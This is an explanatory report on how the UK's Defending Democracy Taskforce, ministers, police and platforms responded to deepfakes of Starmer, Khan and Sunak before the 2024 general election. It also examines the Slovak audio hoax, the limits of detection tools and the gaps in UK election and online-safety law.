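# How the UK's Defending Democracy Taskforce responded to AI deepfakes before the 2024 general election

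## What the taskforce was and why ministers feared deepfakes

The Defending Democracy Taskforce is a group of British ministers, officials, police and intelligence agencies that coordinates the protection of the country's elections and democratic institutions. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in November 2022, and the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, chaired it until the general election of 4 July 2024. Deepfakes are audio, video or images that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Between October 2023 and January 2024, deepfake audio or video of opposition leader Keir Starmer, London mayor Sadiq Khan and Sunak himself spread online.

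The taskforce was almost a year old when the first of these deepfakes appeared. Its founders had been thinking about Russia, China and Iran, and had hardly considered voice-cloning software.

### Why cloned audio is cheap to make and hard to disprove

Audio is the easiest kind of deepfake to make well, because there is no face or lip movement to get wrong. A user uploads a sample of someone speaking and types a script, which the software reads in that person's voice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried this 240 times with popular tools and the voices of political leaders. The group itself judged 80% of the results convincing and put the cost at virtually nothing, according to its report *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). Global News reported that the samples were two minutes long and came from public videos, and that Sunak and Starmer were among the voices. By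 spring 2024, OpenAI had shown a program that needed only 15 seconds of audio but had held back from a general release, according to the International Press Institute's case study *Fake voices of Europe*.

People are not good at detecting fake speech by ear. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played real and fake speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people and asked them to identify the fakes. They caught 73%, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Unlike people scrolling through social media, they knew that some of the speech was fake. A later study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), found that listeners took a cloned voice to be the real person's in about four cases out of five. When they had to judge whether a voice was real or AI-generated, they spotted only about 60% of the fakes.

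In 2023, Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated recordings, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). To check one clip, he had to ask outside experts for their opinions and point to its odd intonation. A victim's denial doesn't settle the matter, because a politician who had really been recorded would deny it too. If the fake is presented as a private conversation, there is no original to compare it with and there are no witnesses to call. Real recordings can also be doubted. Michael Colborne of the investigative group Bellingcat told the same reporter that people were already dismissing things as AI with no proof.

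### What the taskforce was for

Tugendhat announced the taskforce in the House of Commons on 1 November 2022 and said the Prime Minister had asked him to lead it. His statement, which Parallel Parliament (2022) reproduces from the official record, covered "the full range of threats" to democratic institutions, including physical danger to MPs after the murders of Jo Cox and David Amess. The taskforce built on a Defending Democracy programme that dated from 2019 and on the culture department's Counter Disinformation Unit. That unit was the forerunner of the National Security Online Information Team, which now monitors online disinformation. When the Lords discussed the statement the next day, Labour's Lord Coaker asked when the taskforce would start work and how Parliament would hear about it. The Home Office minister, Lord Sharpe, mostly repeated Tugendhat's words and said he could not answer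 on timing.

The taskforce first met on 28 November 2022. The UK government's *Ministerial Taskforce meets to tackle state threats to UK democracy* (2022) named its primary focus as foreign interference, which means covert or deceptive action for a foreign state to influence another country's politics. The threats it listed included disinformation, interference in elections, parties and universities, attacks on institutions and the people in them, and the repression of exiles living in Britain. Two weeks later, in *Defending democracy in an era of state threats*, Tugendhat (2022) explained the taskforce's purpose more fully to the think tank Policy Exchange. He talked about Russian bots, Chinese pressure on academics and foreign states' hold over the algorithms that choose what young people see, but did not mention deepfakes.

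The mission statement was narrower than the speeches. In a written answer from before the election, available on Parallel Parliament, the Home Office defined the mission as reducing "the risk of foreign interference to the UK's democratic processes, institutions, and society", and making these secure and resilient against it. The same answer named the members:

- ministers and officials from departments including the Home Office, the Cabinet Office, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the local government department and the Department for Education
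- law enforcement
- the intelligence agencies
- Parliament

The Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees UK elections, was not on that list. When a parliamentarian asked about adding it, the Home Office called it "a key partner" that the taskforce engaged with. The commission had a seat on the taskforce by March 2026.

In July 2023 Tugendhat answered a question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2023), about whether the taskforce would publish a plan of action or a report. He promised neither, and described the taskforce as "an enduring Government function" that reported to the Prime Minister through the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that the Prime Minister chairs. The Home Office has since refused to release even the taskforce's agendas and minutes, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025).

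### Who did what

The best public description of the division of work comes from after the election. Jarvis (2025), in *Response to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (JCNSS) letter*, was answering MPs and peers as Tugendhat's Labour successor, so some details may differ from the arrangements of 2023. In outline:

| Department | Job |
|---|---|
| Home Office | Chaired the taskforce, through the security minister |
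| DSIT | Led on AI, on relations with social media companies and on false information online |
| Cabinet Office | Led on foreign interference, through its National Security Secretariat |
| Local government department | Led on elections |

Jarvis wrote that the taskforce could take decisions itself but went to the National Security Council when it needed the government's collective agreement. It had no power over the platforms. DSIT, which did not chair the taskforce, could refer a post such as a faked recording of a party leader to X, Meta, Google or TikTok if officials thought it broke the company's own rules, but the company decided whether to remove it.

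The taskforce created the Joint Election Security Preparedness unit to coordinate election security across government for the general election. The summary site Beyond the Vote (2026) dates the unit to April 2023.

The word "foreign" was the weak point in this design, at least for deepfakes. The mission covered a fake made by a Russian agency to damage a candidate, but not an identical one made by a British prankster or party activist, even if just as many people heard it. An investment scam using the Prime Minister's face fitted even less well, since its aim was money and the politics was incidental. Whether a fake fell within the mission depended on who had made it, which is about the hardest fact to establish for an anonymous audio clip. Usually nobody knows in the first hours, when a response matters most.

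Home-grown fakes were arguably within the taskforce's reach. The 2022 list included "disinformation" without specifying a nationality, and each department kept its ordinary responsibilities regardless of the mission statement. The wording later changed, and by March 2026 the chair was describing a mandate to tackle "the full spectrum of threats to our democracy", according to Westminster Brief's *Defending Democracy Taskforce*.

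### The Slovak clip

Tugendhat gave his clearest early warning about AI and elections in a speech about fraud, *Fraud and AI*, at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. He spoke on the eve of Britain's AI Safety Summit, and the government published the speech on 31 October 2023. He admitted that few AI-powered scams had come to light so far, and said that a fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket had fooled him. His only evidence about elections came from Slovakia, where deepfake audio released just before polling day seemed to feature a prominent politician discussing rigging the vote. Hundreds of thousands had heard it, he said, and "who knows how many votes it changed". He did not mention the fake of Starmer that had circulated in Britain earlier that month.

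Much of the alarm rested on the Slovak case. The clip ran for just over two minutes and showed still photographs of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist, while what sounded like their voices discussed buying votes in Roma villages. According to IPI's reconstruction, metadata showed that the file was made at 10.04am on 28 September 2023, two days before the vote. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, posted it on Telegram at 12.05pm, and Peter Marček, a former MP, posted it on Facebook at 3.05pm. Tódová learned of it about 15 minutes later. Her newspaper called it a hoax at 3.58pm, the police issued a general warning about manipulated recordings at 4.41pm, and AFP published its full analysis at 9.51pm.

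That was a quick response for this kind of incident, but the clip had been public for almost four hours before the first denial. The denial also came during a 48-hour moratorium, when Slovak media could not report on the election and politicians could not comment on it.

Tugendhat's figure for the audience looks high. In early October, *The Times* had written that hundreds of thousands "may" have heard the clip, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Tugendhat left out the "may". Barca's count, which Kőváry Sólymos published a week after the speech, was a little over 100,000 views, plus perhaps 30,000 from one Instagram post. That count almost certainly excludes the chain emails, so the larger number is possible, but nobody has shown that it is right.

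The clip seems unlikely to have changed the result. Robert Fico's party Smer, which wanted to end military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9% to just under 18% for Progressive Slovakia. About three million people voted, so the gap was roughly 150,000 votes, more than all the views Barca counted. The idea of a stolen victory came largely from exit polls that had put Šimečka ahead. But people answer an exit poll after they have voted, so a clip they heard two days earlier cannot explain a gap between the exit poll and the count. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest instead that distrustful Fico supporters would not talk to pollsters. Polls taken before the election had also pointed to a Smer win, though a narrower one, as Deloy (2023) noted in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*.

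De Nadal and Jančárik call the idea of a first election "swung by deepfakes" reductive. They point to years of pro-Kremlin messaging, long-standing sympathy with Russia, fatigue with the war in neighbouring Ukraine and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted. Their commentary does not measure votes, and they also warn against playing deepfakes down, because other politicians passed the clip on as genuine and nobody can see how far it spread in private messages. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues that the audio did help bring disenchanted voters out for Fico, but describes the analysis as speculative for lack of data. Tugendhat's "who knows" is therefore still accurate, though the limited evidence leans against a decisive effect.

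Ministers held up the clip as a warning, but the public evidence does not show that it was foreign interference. On the morning it appeared, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the Slovak vote, an accusation that closely matched the fake. Slovakia's official in charge of hybrid threats said he could not prove a connection. The clip could be traced only as far as a private Telegram account, and in January 2024 a prosecutor declined to open an investigation. The people known to have spread it most widely were Slovak politicians.

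### From the intelligence agencies to the Home Secretary

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber threats, took a calmer view than the minister in its *Annual Review 2023*, published on 14 November 2023. It noted that Britain votes with pencil and paper, which makes it very difficult to tamper with the count by computer. The NCSC was more concerned about AI making existing techniques easier than about anything entirely new. It predicted that language models would "almost certainly" generate fabricated content before the next election, that lifelike bots would make disinformation easier to spread, and that deepfake campaigns would "likely" become more advanced.

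In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" conventionally means a probability of 95% or more, and "likely" means about 55 to 75%. If the NCSC was keeping to that scale, it was much less sure about deepfakes than about machine-written text. Its chapter on elections cited no deepfakes, British or foreign. The firmest evidence in the chapter concerned attackers' persistent attempts to get into the personal accounts of politicians and other people of interest.

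Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records an exchange in the Lords on 4 December, when Labour's Lord Bassam raised the fake audio of Khan and asked what ministers were doing to protect the coming election. Viscount Camrose, the DSIT minister responsible for AI, agreed that the matter was "extremely urgent" and said that few things could be more catastrophic than a loss of faith in the electoral process. This fear was broader than Tugendhat's and harder to test, and Camrose offered no evidence of his own about how likely such a loss was. He pointed to the Online Safety Act and to the taskforce, which would learn from allies holding their own elections.

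In late February 2024, before a trip to meet American technology companies, Home Secretary James Cleverly, whose department ran the taskforce, warned in *The Times* that people working for states such as Russia and Iran could use AI-generated fakes to try to sway the general election. This was almost exactly the kind of threat the taskforce was meant to counter. The fakes of Starmer, Khan and Sunak had all circulated by then, but no public evidence tied any of these fakes to a foreign state.

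## How ministers reacted to the Starmer, Khan and Sunak fakes

### Starmer, October 2023

On the morning of Sunday 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party conference opened in Liverpool, an X account posted a 25-second recording of what sounded like Keir Starmer losing his temper. Over loud background noise, the voice swears at someone about a tablet computer and calls them a "bloody moron". The account's owner claimed to have obtained audio of Starmer abusing his staff and said a sound engineer had vouched for it, according to The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear*.

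The account that posted the Starmer audio was a poor source. Sky News' *Deepfake audio of Sir Keir Starmer released on first day* (2023) reported that it had fewer than 3,000 followers. The fact-checking charity Full Fact looked into the account's history in *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing* (2023). In August the owner had claimed to have interviewed Starmer and heard him support the death penalty. The owner then posted a photograph of a television apparently showing the story on BBC News at 1.28pm on 22 August. Full Fact checked the broadcast and found that the presenters were discussing chess at that minute. The Record found a deleted post by the same person that read, "People lie about Keir Starmer? Good. And I'm one of them."

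The clip still spread, with 764,000 views when the Express website published *Top Tory defends Keir Starmer over scary ‘deepfake' video* (2023) that Sunday and nearly 1.5 million by Monday afternoon, according to Politico's *Keir Starmer suffers UK politics’ first deepfake moment* (2023). George Galloway, a former Labour MP, was among those who promoted it. Byline Times' *We’ve Only Seen the Tip of the Iceberg* (2023) reported that at least one national newspaper journalist shared it as real.

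Labour was slow to deny that the recording was real. Express reported that aides seemed indignant at having to respond and issued a categorical denial only as the views mounted. Full Fact got no official comment, though party sources said the clip was fake. Meanwhile, a left-wing website published a story saying Labour had "failed to deny" the recording, because the press office had not answered the site's inquiry after three hours.

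Conservative MPs were more forthright. Simon Clarke told his followers to ignore a "deep fake audio", and Matt Warman called it "a new low". Tugendhat wrote on X that a fake recording of Starmer was going around and asked people not to "forward to amplify it". "Deepfakes threaten our freedom," he added, and said this was why the taskforce and the Prime Minister's work on AI were critical. The clip would have fallen within the taskforce's mission if it had come from a foreign source, but nobody knew whether it had.

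Tugendhat's denial carried more weight than one from Labour would have, because the Conservatives were about 17 points behind in the polls and stood to gain from letting the story run. But he gave no evidence, and he did not reply when Full Fact asked what his assessment was based on.

The Record "understands" that an official analysis confirmed the file was fake. The government has not published that analysis, and The Record did not report who carried it out, how or when, so it is unclear whether Tugendhat had seen a result before he posted or was making a sensible guess.

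Outside government, two companies that sell deepfake detection gave the audio different scores. Reality Defender rated it 75% likely to be manipulated. Its chief executive, Ben Colman, said the company had tested a copy of a copy and always gives a probability rather than a definite verdict. He also thought the maker had added background noise to evade detection. Resemble AI's software scored the audio as 100% fake.

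Mike Russell, an audio engineer with more than 25 years' experience, got the opposite answer. He isolated the voice and ran it through a detector from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which put the chance of manipulation at 2%. The write-up on the website of his firm, Music Radio Creative, concluded that the clip "may in fact be real". The 2% deserves very little weight, because the same detector flagged Russell's own clone of Starmer's voice but classified it as real once he had edited it and added effects. Russell told Full Fact that it was "impossible to confirm 100%" either way.

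People who listened closely found some better clues. Glen Tarman of Full Fact noticed glitches in the background noise and a phrase that seemed to repeat with identical intonation, according to WIRED's *Deepfake Audio Is a Political Nightmare* (2023). Oli Buckley, a cyber security professor at the University of East Anglia, told The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet, that the words got angrier while the tone stayed "quite flat and level".

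Full Fact concluded on 11 October that there was no evidence the clip was genuine. It could not say whether someone had made it with AI, edited real speech or hired an impersonator. That is a weaker claim than ministers made, and it fits the public evidence better. The clip was very probably fake, but the best public evidence for this is the record of the person who posted it.

Bloomberg Law's *Battle With X Over Starmer Deepfake Highlights UK Election Worry* (2024) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Labour officials asked X to take the Starmer clip down and the company ignored them. *The impact of deepfakes on the UK general election* (2024), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives a slightly different account, in which X refused, saying it could not prove the recording was fake. X's rules ban deceptive media but allow it to leave a post up when it cannot "reliably determine"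 whether the media has been altered. The government's analysis might have met that test, but it is not publicly known whether anyone sent it to X.

The same account posted another clip during the conference, and people often confuse the two. The Starmer voice in this one complains that someone shouted at him for being a Tory, asks why the conference has to be in Liverpool every year and says "I f***ing hate Liverpool". The clip has circulated for much longer than the tablet one, perhaps because the conference keeps returning to the city. One post of it on X drew over 400,000 views in 2024, according to Full Fact's *No evidence old audio clip supposedly of Keir Starmer* (2024). It reappeared on the eve of the 2025 conference, when Starmer was Prime Minister, and one post on X drew more than 270,000 views and another on TikTok 240,000, according to Full Fact's *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears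 ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025). Full Fact has never found evidence that the clip is real or been able to say how it was made.

### Khan, November 2023

The fake of Sadiq Khan appeared at a much more dangerous moment. A large pro-Palestinian march was due in London on Armistice Day, Saturday 11 November. Rishi Sunak had described the plan as disrespectful, and his Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, had called for the march to be cancelled. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, said the intelligence he had did not justify a ban.

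The recording was made to sound like a leak, and its script closely followed that week's news. Longer versions begin with the Khan voice saying "this is a private conversation", and people shared different extracts. In one, the voice says "I don't give a flying shit about the Remembrance weekend" and calls the "one-million-man Palestinian march" paramount. In another, it asks why Remembrance weekend could not take place a week later. The voice also boasts "I control the Met Police" and describes a meeting between Sunak and Rowley as a waste of time.

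Accounts on Facebook and X spread the clip on Friday 10 November. Khan's office told Full Fact that it was fake and that far-right groups were circulating it. The Metropolitan Police described it the same day as "artificial audio" and passed it to specialist officers, but did not explain how they knew. Full Fact, again more cautious, could not establish how the audio was made, but noted in *No evidence clip of Sadiq Khan supposedly calling for ‘Remembrance weekend’* that Khan had recently called the commemorations "a hugely important part of our national calendar".

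Tugendhat responded almost as he had in October. He said there was a fake recording of the mayor, asked people not to "repost or amplify it" and said the police were investigating. Khan wrote on X, the Alloa Advertiser reported, that the far right had been sharing "deepfake audio" of him while he hosted an interfaith Remembrance event.

The police inquiry was short. By 11 November specialist officers had decided that the clip "does not constitute a criminal offence", according to BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met*. But the force did not quite let the matter go. In February 2024 it called this an initial review, and said officers were still looking at related material and consulting the Crown Prosecution Service because the technology was so new, according to The Independent's *Fake audio clips nearly caused ‘serious disorder’, says Sadiq Khan*. (The offences that might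 have applied belong to the law of the time, which had none written for a political deepfake.)

DSIT responded more slowly. On 13 November a peer asked what the government was doing about fake audio, and Viscount Camrose replied for the department two weeks later, according to Parallel Parliament's *Audio Recordings* (2023). He acknowledged that tools for faking audio could help criminals commit offences such as fraud, and pointed to the new Online Safety Act.

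Journalists got further than the police in tracing the clip. Marianna Spring, a BBC reporter, used a screengrab to trace it to HJB News, a TikTok account that carried anti-immigration and some racist material under the tagline "Keeping it real". The account had posted the audio on 9 November, hours before it went viral. The BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him* describes her phone call with the man behind the account, who gave his name only as Henry. He denied making the clip and said he posted "news that could be real with a sense of humour". He had written "well that's a relief" on X after the police announcement.

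Spring thought he had probably made the clip, since she could find no earlier trace of it online. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because people can share a clip in private messages before anyone posts it publicly. Still, her findings pointed to a man with a grudge against the mayor rather than a foreign intelligence service. Jeremy Davis, who ran an X account with more than 58,000 followers, was one of those who helped the clip go viral. He apologised to Khan for what he called "a big mistake", though he still suspected that the mayor held similar views.

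Khan told the BBC in February 2024 that "we almost had serious disorder" and that the clip's creator had got away with it. Counter-protesters did clash with police on the day, and police made about 120 arrests, mostly of people from the far-right side. The clip may well have brought more people out or made them angrier, but no public evidence connects it to any of the arrests. The police had already warned of clashes with far-right groups and planned to deploy almost 2,000 officers over the weekend, and the march had been the subject of a bitter political row for days. Khan's other evidence, a BBC finding that the clip set off a spike in hateful comments about him, is firmer.

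Khan also complained that no social media company had contacted him or the authorities while the clip was going viral. TikTok said it had spoken to both his office and the police that November about how it handles such content. Both accounts can be true, since TikTok did not say it had made contact while the clip was spreading. The company told the BBC that it bans synthetic media with the likeness of "any real private figure", but Khan, as mayor of London, is a public figure.

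The Khan clip circulated again before the London mayoral election in May 2024. On 2 April, a TikTok user posted an extract with a caption calling it a sackable offence and asking people to share it. Others passed on the link with messages such as "Get this guy out of office in May". By then Full Fact (2024) was willing to call the recording a likely deepfake, partly because of an unnatural pause before the words "Palestinian march". It did not quote scores from detection tools because it had found that the tools did not work consistently.

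### Sunak, January 2024

Unlike the other fakes, those of Rishi Sunak were paid Facebook adverts, and the people behind them wanted money. In one, a deepfake of the BBC newsreader Sarah Campbell announces that Sunak has "secretly been earning colossal sums" from a project meant for ordinary citizens. A fake Sunak then says he was only testing it for the public's safety. The project is supposedly an Elon Musk app that trades shares with a 95% success rate, and viewers can join with a minimum deposit of 200. The fake Sunak's warning of "a catch in this honey barrel" sounds like a bad translation.

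Anyone who clicked went to a fake BBC News page promoting an investment platform called Quantum AI. The scammers pressed people to make a deposit, showed them a balance that appeared to grow and then refused to let them withdraw it.

Marcus Beard exposed the campaign. He had led the government's work against online misinformation during the pandemic and now ran a research company, Fenimore Harper. For Fenimore Harper's *Over 100 Deep-Faked Rishi Sunak Ads Found on Meta’s Advertising Platform* (2024), the company searched the Ad Library, a public archive in which Facebook's owner, Meta, lists adverts on politics and social issues. It covered the month from 8 December 2023 to 8 January 2024 and found:

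- 143 adverts, with "over 100" as the headline number of Sunak deepfakes
- 75 Facebook pages that had published them
- spending of up to £12,929, from 23 countries
- a possible reach of up to 462,000 people

The 462,000 figure is probably the maximum number of times the adverts were shown, in which case fewer people saw them, possibly far fewer. Meta gives a range for each advert instead of an exact audience. Fenimore Harper explained in a later report on a similar campaign, *43% of Meta Ads about Starmer Contain Harmful Financial Disinformation*, that these ranges count impressions and that it reports the maximum. An impression is one showing of an advert on a screen, so a person who sees three adverts counts three times. The company probably used the same method in January.

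The number of adverts is probably too low. The search covered only adverts that Meta had listed as political, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) later found identical Quantum AI videos under other labels.

The payments from 23 countries do not amount to foreign interference either, because they reveal little about where the scammers were. Two of the pages belonged to a film company in São Paulo and a printer in Bangladesh. Both businesses appeared legitimate, and Fenimore Harper suspected that the scammers had taken over their advertising accounts.

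The Guardian's *Slew of deepfake video adverts of Sunak on Facebook raises alarm* (2024) put the spending at "more than" £12,929, although Fenimore Harper had given that sum as the maximum. It also quoted an unnamed government spokesperson, who said that ministers were working through the taskforce and other teams to be ready to "rapidly respond to any threats to our democratic processes". The spokesperson added that the Online Safety Act would make platforms remove illegal disinformation quickly. The statement did not mention fraud or warn people not to put money into Quantum AI.

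Meta's spokesperson said the company had disabled the "vast majority" of the adverts before the research came out, and that less than 0.5% of UK users had seen any one of them. Fenimore Harper had written that very few appeared to have been removed. Without the removal dates, outsiders cannot tell who was right, or how long each advert ran before Meta acted. The 0.5% figure is for single adverts, so it does not show how many users saw at least one of the 143.

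The campaign included more adverts than those counted in a single month. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 321 British adverts for Quantum AI that carried a political or social label and had up to 1.2 million views in total. Some used Starmer's face instead of Sunak's. People wrote in online reviews that the doctored videos had cost them money, in one case all their savings. After Starmer became Prime Minister, scammers used him in adverts for a similar scheme called Immediate Edge. Fenimore Harper counted 259 of those adverts in the month after the election, 43% of all the adverts on Meta's platforms that mentioned him.

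### Did the denials help?

Politicians called the Starmer clip fake within hours, and Khan's office and the police did the same on the day the clip of him went viral. The Sunak adverts had been running for at least a month before a private company exposed them. They were also the easiest to disprove, because people could tell without technical analysis that the Prime Minister was not selling a share-trading app, whereas the Starmer clip could have been a real recording of him in a bad mood.

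The view counts for the Starmer clip offer some evidence about the effect of a minister's warning. The Express article that reported 764,000 views already quoted Clarke and Tugendhat, so about half of the eventual 1.5 million views came after they had spoken. The warnings clearly did not stop the clip from spreading, but the counts don't show that they helped it spread. It was already spreading quickly within hours of being posted, and no one knows how many views it would have reached if the two men had said nothing. Many of the later viewers had presumably read that it was fake and wanted to hear it, and their views did Starmer no harm. The count had almost stopped rising by Wednesday, when Full Fact still put it at just over 1.5 million.

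The warning was probably worth giving, because the Starmer clip was already famous and the silence from Labour's press office was becoming a story. The case for a warning about the Khan clip was stronger, because a march and a counter-protest were due the next day. But if only a few hundred people had heard a clip, the same post from a minister could easily have spread it to many more. The official advice that candidates later received on replying to fakes had to deal with that risk.

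Tugendhat's approach was also weak because he asked the public to take his word for it. Full Fact cited his statement and Clarke's among its reasons for doubting the Starmer clip, even though neither man had shown how he knew. Some people drew the opposite conclusion, and after the debunking a writer for the website Dorset Eye predicted that "anything the establishment does not like, they will blame on AI", according to Byline Times. Publishing even a short summary of the government's analysis would have eased some of that suspicion and given X less of an excuse.

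The Sunak adverts spread because someone paid Facebook to show them, so a warning from a minister could not have given them much extra reach. It might also have stopped some people from losing their deposits. Yet in this case the government's published reply came from a spokesperson and was about democracy.

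## What law, guidance and plans were in place for the election

In late January 2024, two weeks after the Sunak adverts came to light, the Home Office answered a written question about what the taskforce was doing to reduce the threat of deepfakes in elections. Tugendhat (2024) wrote in *Elections* that the taskforce's mandate included "digitally manipulated content" and that "a robust system" was in place to respond rapidly during election periods. He also cited four protections: the Online Safety Act, a duty on the communications regulator Ofcom to improve media literacy, new rules on digital imprints, and the AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

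The summit and Ofcom's duty could do little for a campaign in 2024. The summit was a discussion between governments and companies. Ofcom's duty was to help people judge whether online material is reliable and authentic, which is sensible but takes years. That left the Online Safety Act and the imprint rules. Parallel Parliament's *Deepfakes* (2024) reproduces a fuller list that Viscount Camrose gave the Lords in May, which added three criminal offences that could apply to a deepfake.

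| Law | What it covers | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about a candidate (Representation of the People Act 1983) | Publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, to affect the result | Decades before 2024 |
| Digital imprints (Elections Act 2022) | Showing who is behind online campaign material | 1 November 2023 |
| Foreign interference (National Security Act 2023) | Coercion, misrepresentation or other crimes for a foreign power, to influence how people vote, among other things | 20 December 2023 |
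| False communications (Online Safety Act 2023) | Sending a message known to be false, intending to harm people likely to encounter it | 31 January 2024 |
| Platforms' duties on illegal content (Online Safety Act 2023) | Removing illegal posts, including illegal deepfakes | 17 March 2025 |

### The duty to remove illegal posts

Tugendhat wrote that the Online Safety Act "places new requirements" on platforms to remove illegal disinformation as soon as they become aware of it. Parliament had passed the Act, but nobody could enforce those requirements until more than eight months after the election. On 17 March 2025 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, by then a DSIT minister, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which examined the taskforce's work, that it was "a historic day" because the power to tackle illegal posts took effect "from today" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). Camrose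 was therefore describing a future duty as if it already applied when he told the Lords in May 2024 that illegal political deepfakes "must be removed".

Jones had asked the question that Camrose was answering that day. She was then a Labour peer in opposition and spoke of "the deepfake gap left by the Online Safety Act", but later, as a minister, she told the Joint Committee that the Act "does cover deepfakes". Her earlier description was closer to the truth, because the Act obliges companies to remove illegal content, and making a deepfake of a politician is not in itself illegal. A company has to decide whether a post amounts to another offence, which usually depends on what an anonymous person knew and intended.

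### What the offences cover

The ban on false statements about a candidate best fits a fake released during a campaign. The *Joint Guidance for Candidates in Elections*, written by police chiefs, prosecutors, the College of Policing and the Electoral Commission, explains the ban's limits. The statement must concern the candidate's personal character or conduct, so a lie about their political views does not count. It must also be made to affect the election of a candidate, so the offence applies only during election periods. Anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true has a defence.

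A fake recording of a candidate admitting to taking bribes would probably fall under this offence, but a fake of the candidate promising to double council tax probably would not, even though it might lose them more votes. The Starmer clip appeared in October 2023, nine months before the general election, which was too early for the offence to apply. A TikTok user reposted the Khan clip in April 2024, only a month before the London mayoral election, but it was mostly about politics and policing.

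The Crown Prosecution Service's *Election Offences*, last updated in October 2019, lists the penalty as a fine and does not mention deepfakes. Prosecutors have a year to start a case. Anyone convicted is also barred from elected office for a time, which might deter a rival candidate but not an anonymous prankster.

Counsel magazine's *Deepfake elections* points out that it is a separate offence to deceive someone about how an election is run. A deepfake of an official announcing that polling stations had closed early could therefore break the law even if it didn't mention a candidate.

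The false communications offence took effect the day after Tugendhat's answer. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences* sets out what prosecutors must prove:

- the person sent a message containing information they knew to be false
- they intended it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience
- they had no reasonable excuse

Forwarding a message counts as sending it, and the harm need not happen. But Jeremy Davis, who shared the Khan clip and later apologised, would have committed no offence if he believed it was real. Persuading people to vote differently is also not the kind of harm the law covers. Someone who released a fake to start a fight between two groups of marchers would be much easier to prosecute than someone who released one to win a marginal seat. A candidate could be part of the "likely audience", so an intention to cause them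 serious distress might be enough, but a prosecutor would need evidence of that intention.

The foreign interference offence avoids that problem because it covers conduct aimed at interfering with how people vote. But prosecutors have to connect the conduct to a foreign power, so the offence, like the taskforce's original mission, does not cover home-grown fakes.

An imprint shows who is responsible for campaign material, but not whether the material is true, so a deepfake advert with a correct imprint would comply with the imprint rules. The rules apply to paid political adverts from anyone, but to unpaid posts only from parties, candidates and certain other campaigners. An anonymous member of the public could therefore post a fake on X without an imprint. The Electoral Commission enforces the rules, but a spokesperson told Byline Times that it had no remit "on deepfakes or the content of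 campaign material". A commission statement republished by Ekklesia said that no UK organisation has the power to regulate that content.

### Could anyone have prosecuted a political deepfake?

Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases, thought the authorities were not making enough use of existing law. It commissioned advice from the lawyer Racheal Muldoon, who concluded that Parliament had "likely intended" the false communications offence to include non-sexual deepfakes. The group's solicitors sent the advice to Ofcom on 30 May 2024, five weeks before polling day. Their letter, Good Law Practice's *Deepfakes* (2024), contrasted the advice with the Metropolitan Police's decision that the Khan clip was not a crime.

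The two views do not really conflict. The letter dated the Khan clip to February 2024, when the new offence was in force, but the clip had appeared the previous November, so the police had to apply older laws. These banned knowingly false messages only if the sender meant to cause distress, anxiety, annoyance or inconvenience. Muldoon's advice is a reason to think that a similar clip might have led to a prosecution in the summer of 2024, but it does not show that the police were wrong in 2023.

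Muldoon also called Ofcom's draft guidance for platforms "deficient". Ofcom had told companies to consider the context of a post when deciding whether it was illegal, but gave no examples. The guidance mentioned deepfakes explicitly only twice, neither time in connection with false communications. Muldoon suggested that companies could take account of positive results from detection software. Detection tools disagreed about the Starmer clip, so a positive result would have been weak evidence in that case. A positive result also cannot show that the person who posted a clip knew it was false.

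The Crown Prosecution Service confirmed that political deepfakes were subject to the criminal law and could lead to prosecutions, but saw no need for the updated guidance the campaigners wanted, according to Good Law Project's *Crown Prosecution Service confirms political deepfakes could be prosecuted* (2024), published on 7 June. The service had revised its guidance on 31 January, when the new offences took effect. On 2 July, two days before the vote, the campaigners wrote again to complain that the guidance was "almost silent" on political deepfakes and concentrated on sexual ones. They argued in Good Law Project's *CPS guidance on deepfakes still falls woefully short* (2024) that police and prosecutors were having to read "between its lines".

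The campaigners had a good point. A local officer who received a complaint from a candidate in June 2024 would have found a 2019 page on election offences, written before cheap voice cloning, and a newer page that discussed deepfakes mainly as sexual images. Prosecutors don't need a special section for every new method of deception, and the elements of the offence are the same for a cloned voice as for a typed message. But the guidance could have included a worked example of a faked candidate in one paragraph. By early June, Good Law Project knew of no prosecution for a political deepfake in Britain.

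### Asking the platforms

During the campaign, the government relied mainly on asking platforms to take down fakes, because nobody could yet enforce the duty to remove illegal posts. DSIT's National Security Online Information Team had what Jones called a "trusted flagger" relationship with the platforms, which usually means they look at an organisation's reports sooner. She told the Joint Committee that through this relationship "we can get social media companies to take that down".

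Jarvis was more careful in his letter to the committee a month later, writing that DSIT "could not require platforms to remove content". The department also met X, Google, Meta and TikTok to share information about trends. Jarvis did not say how many posts the department referred or whether any were deepfakes.

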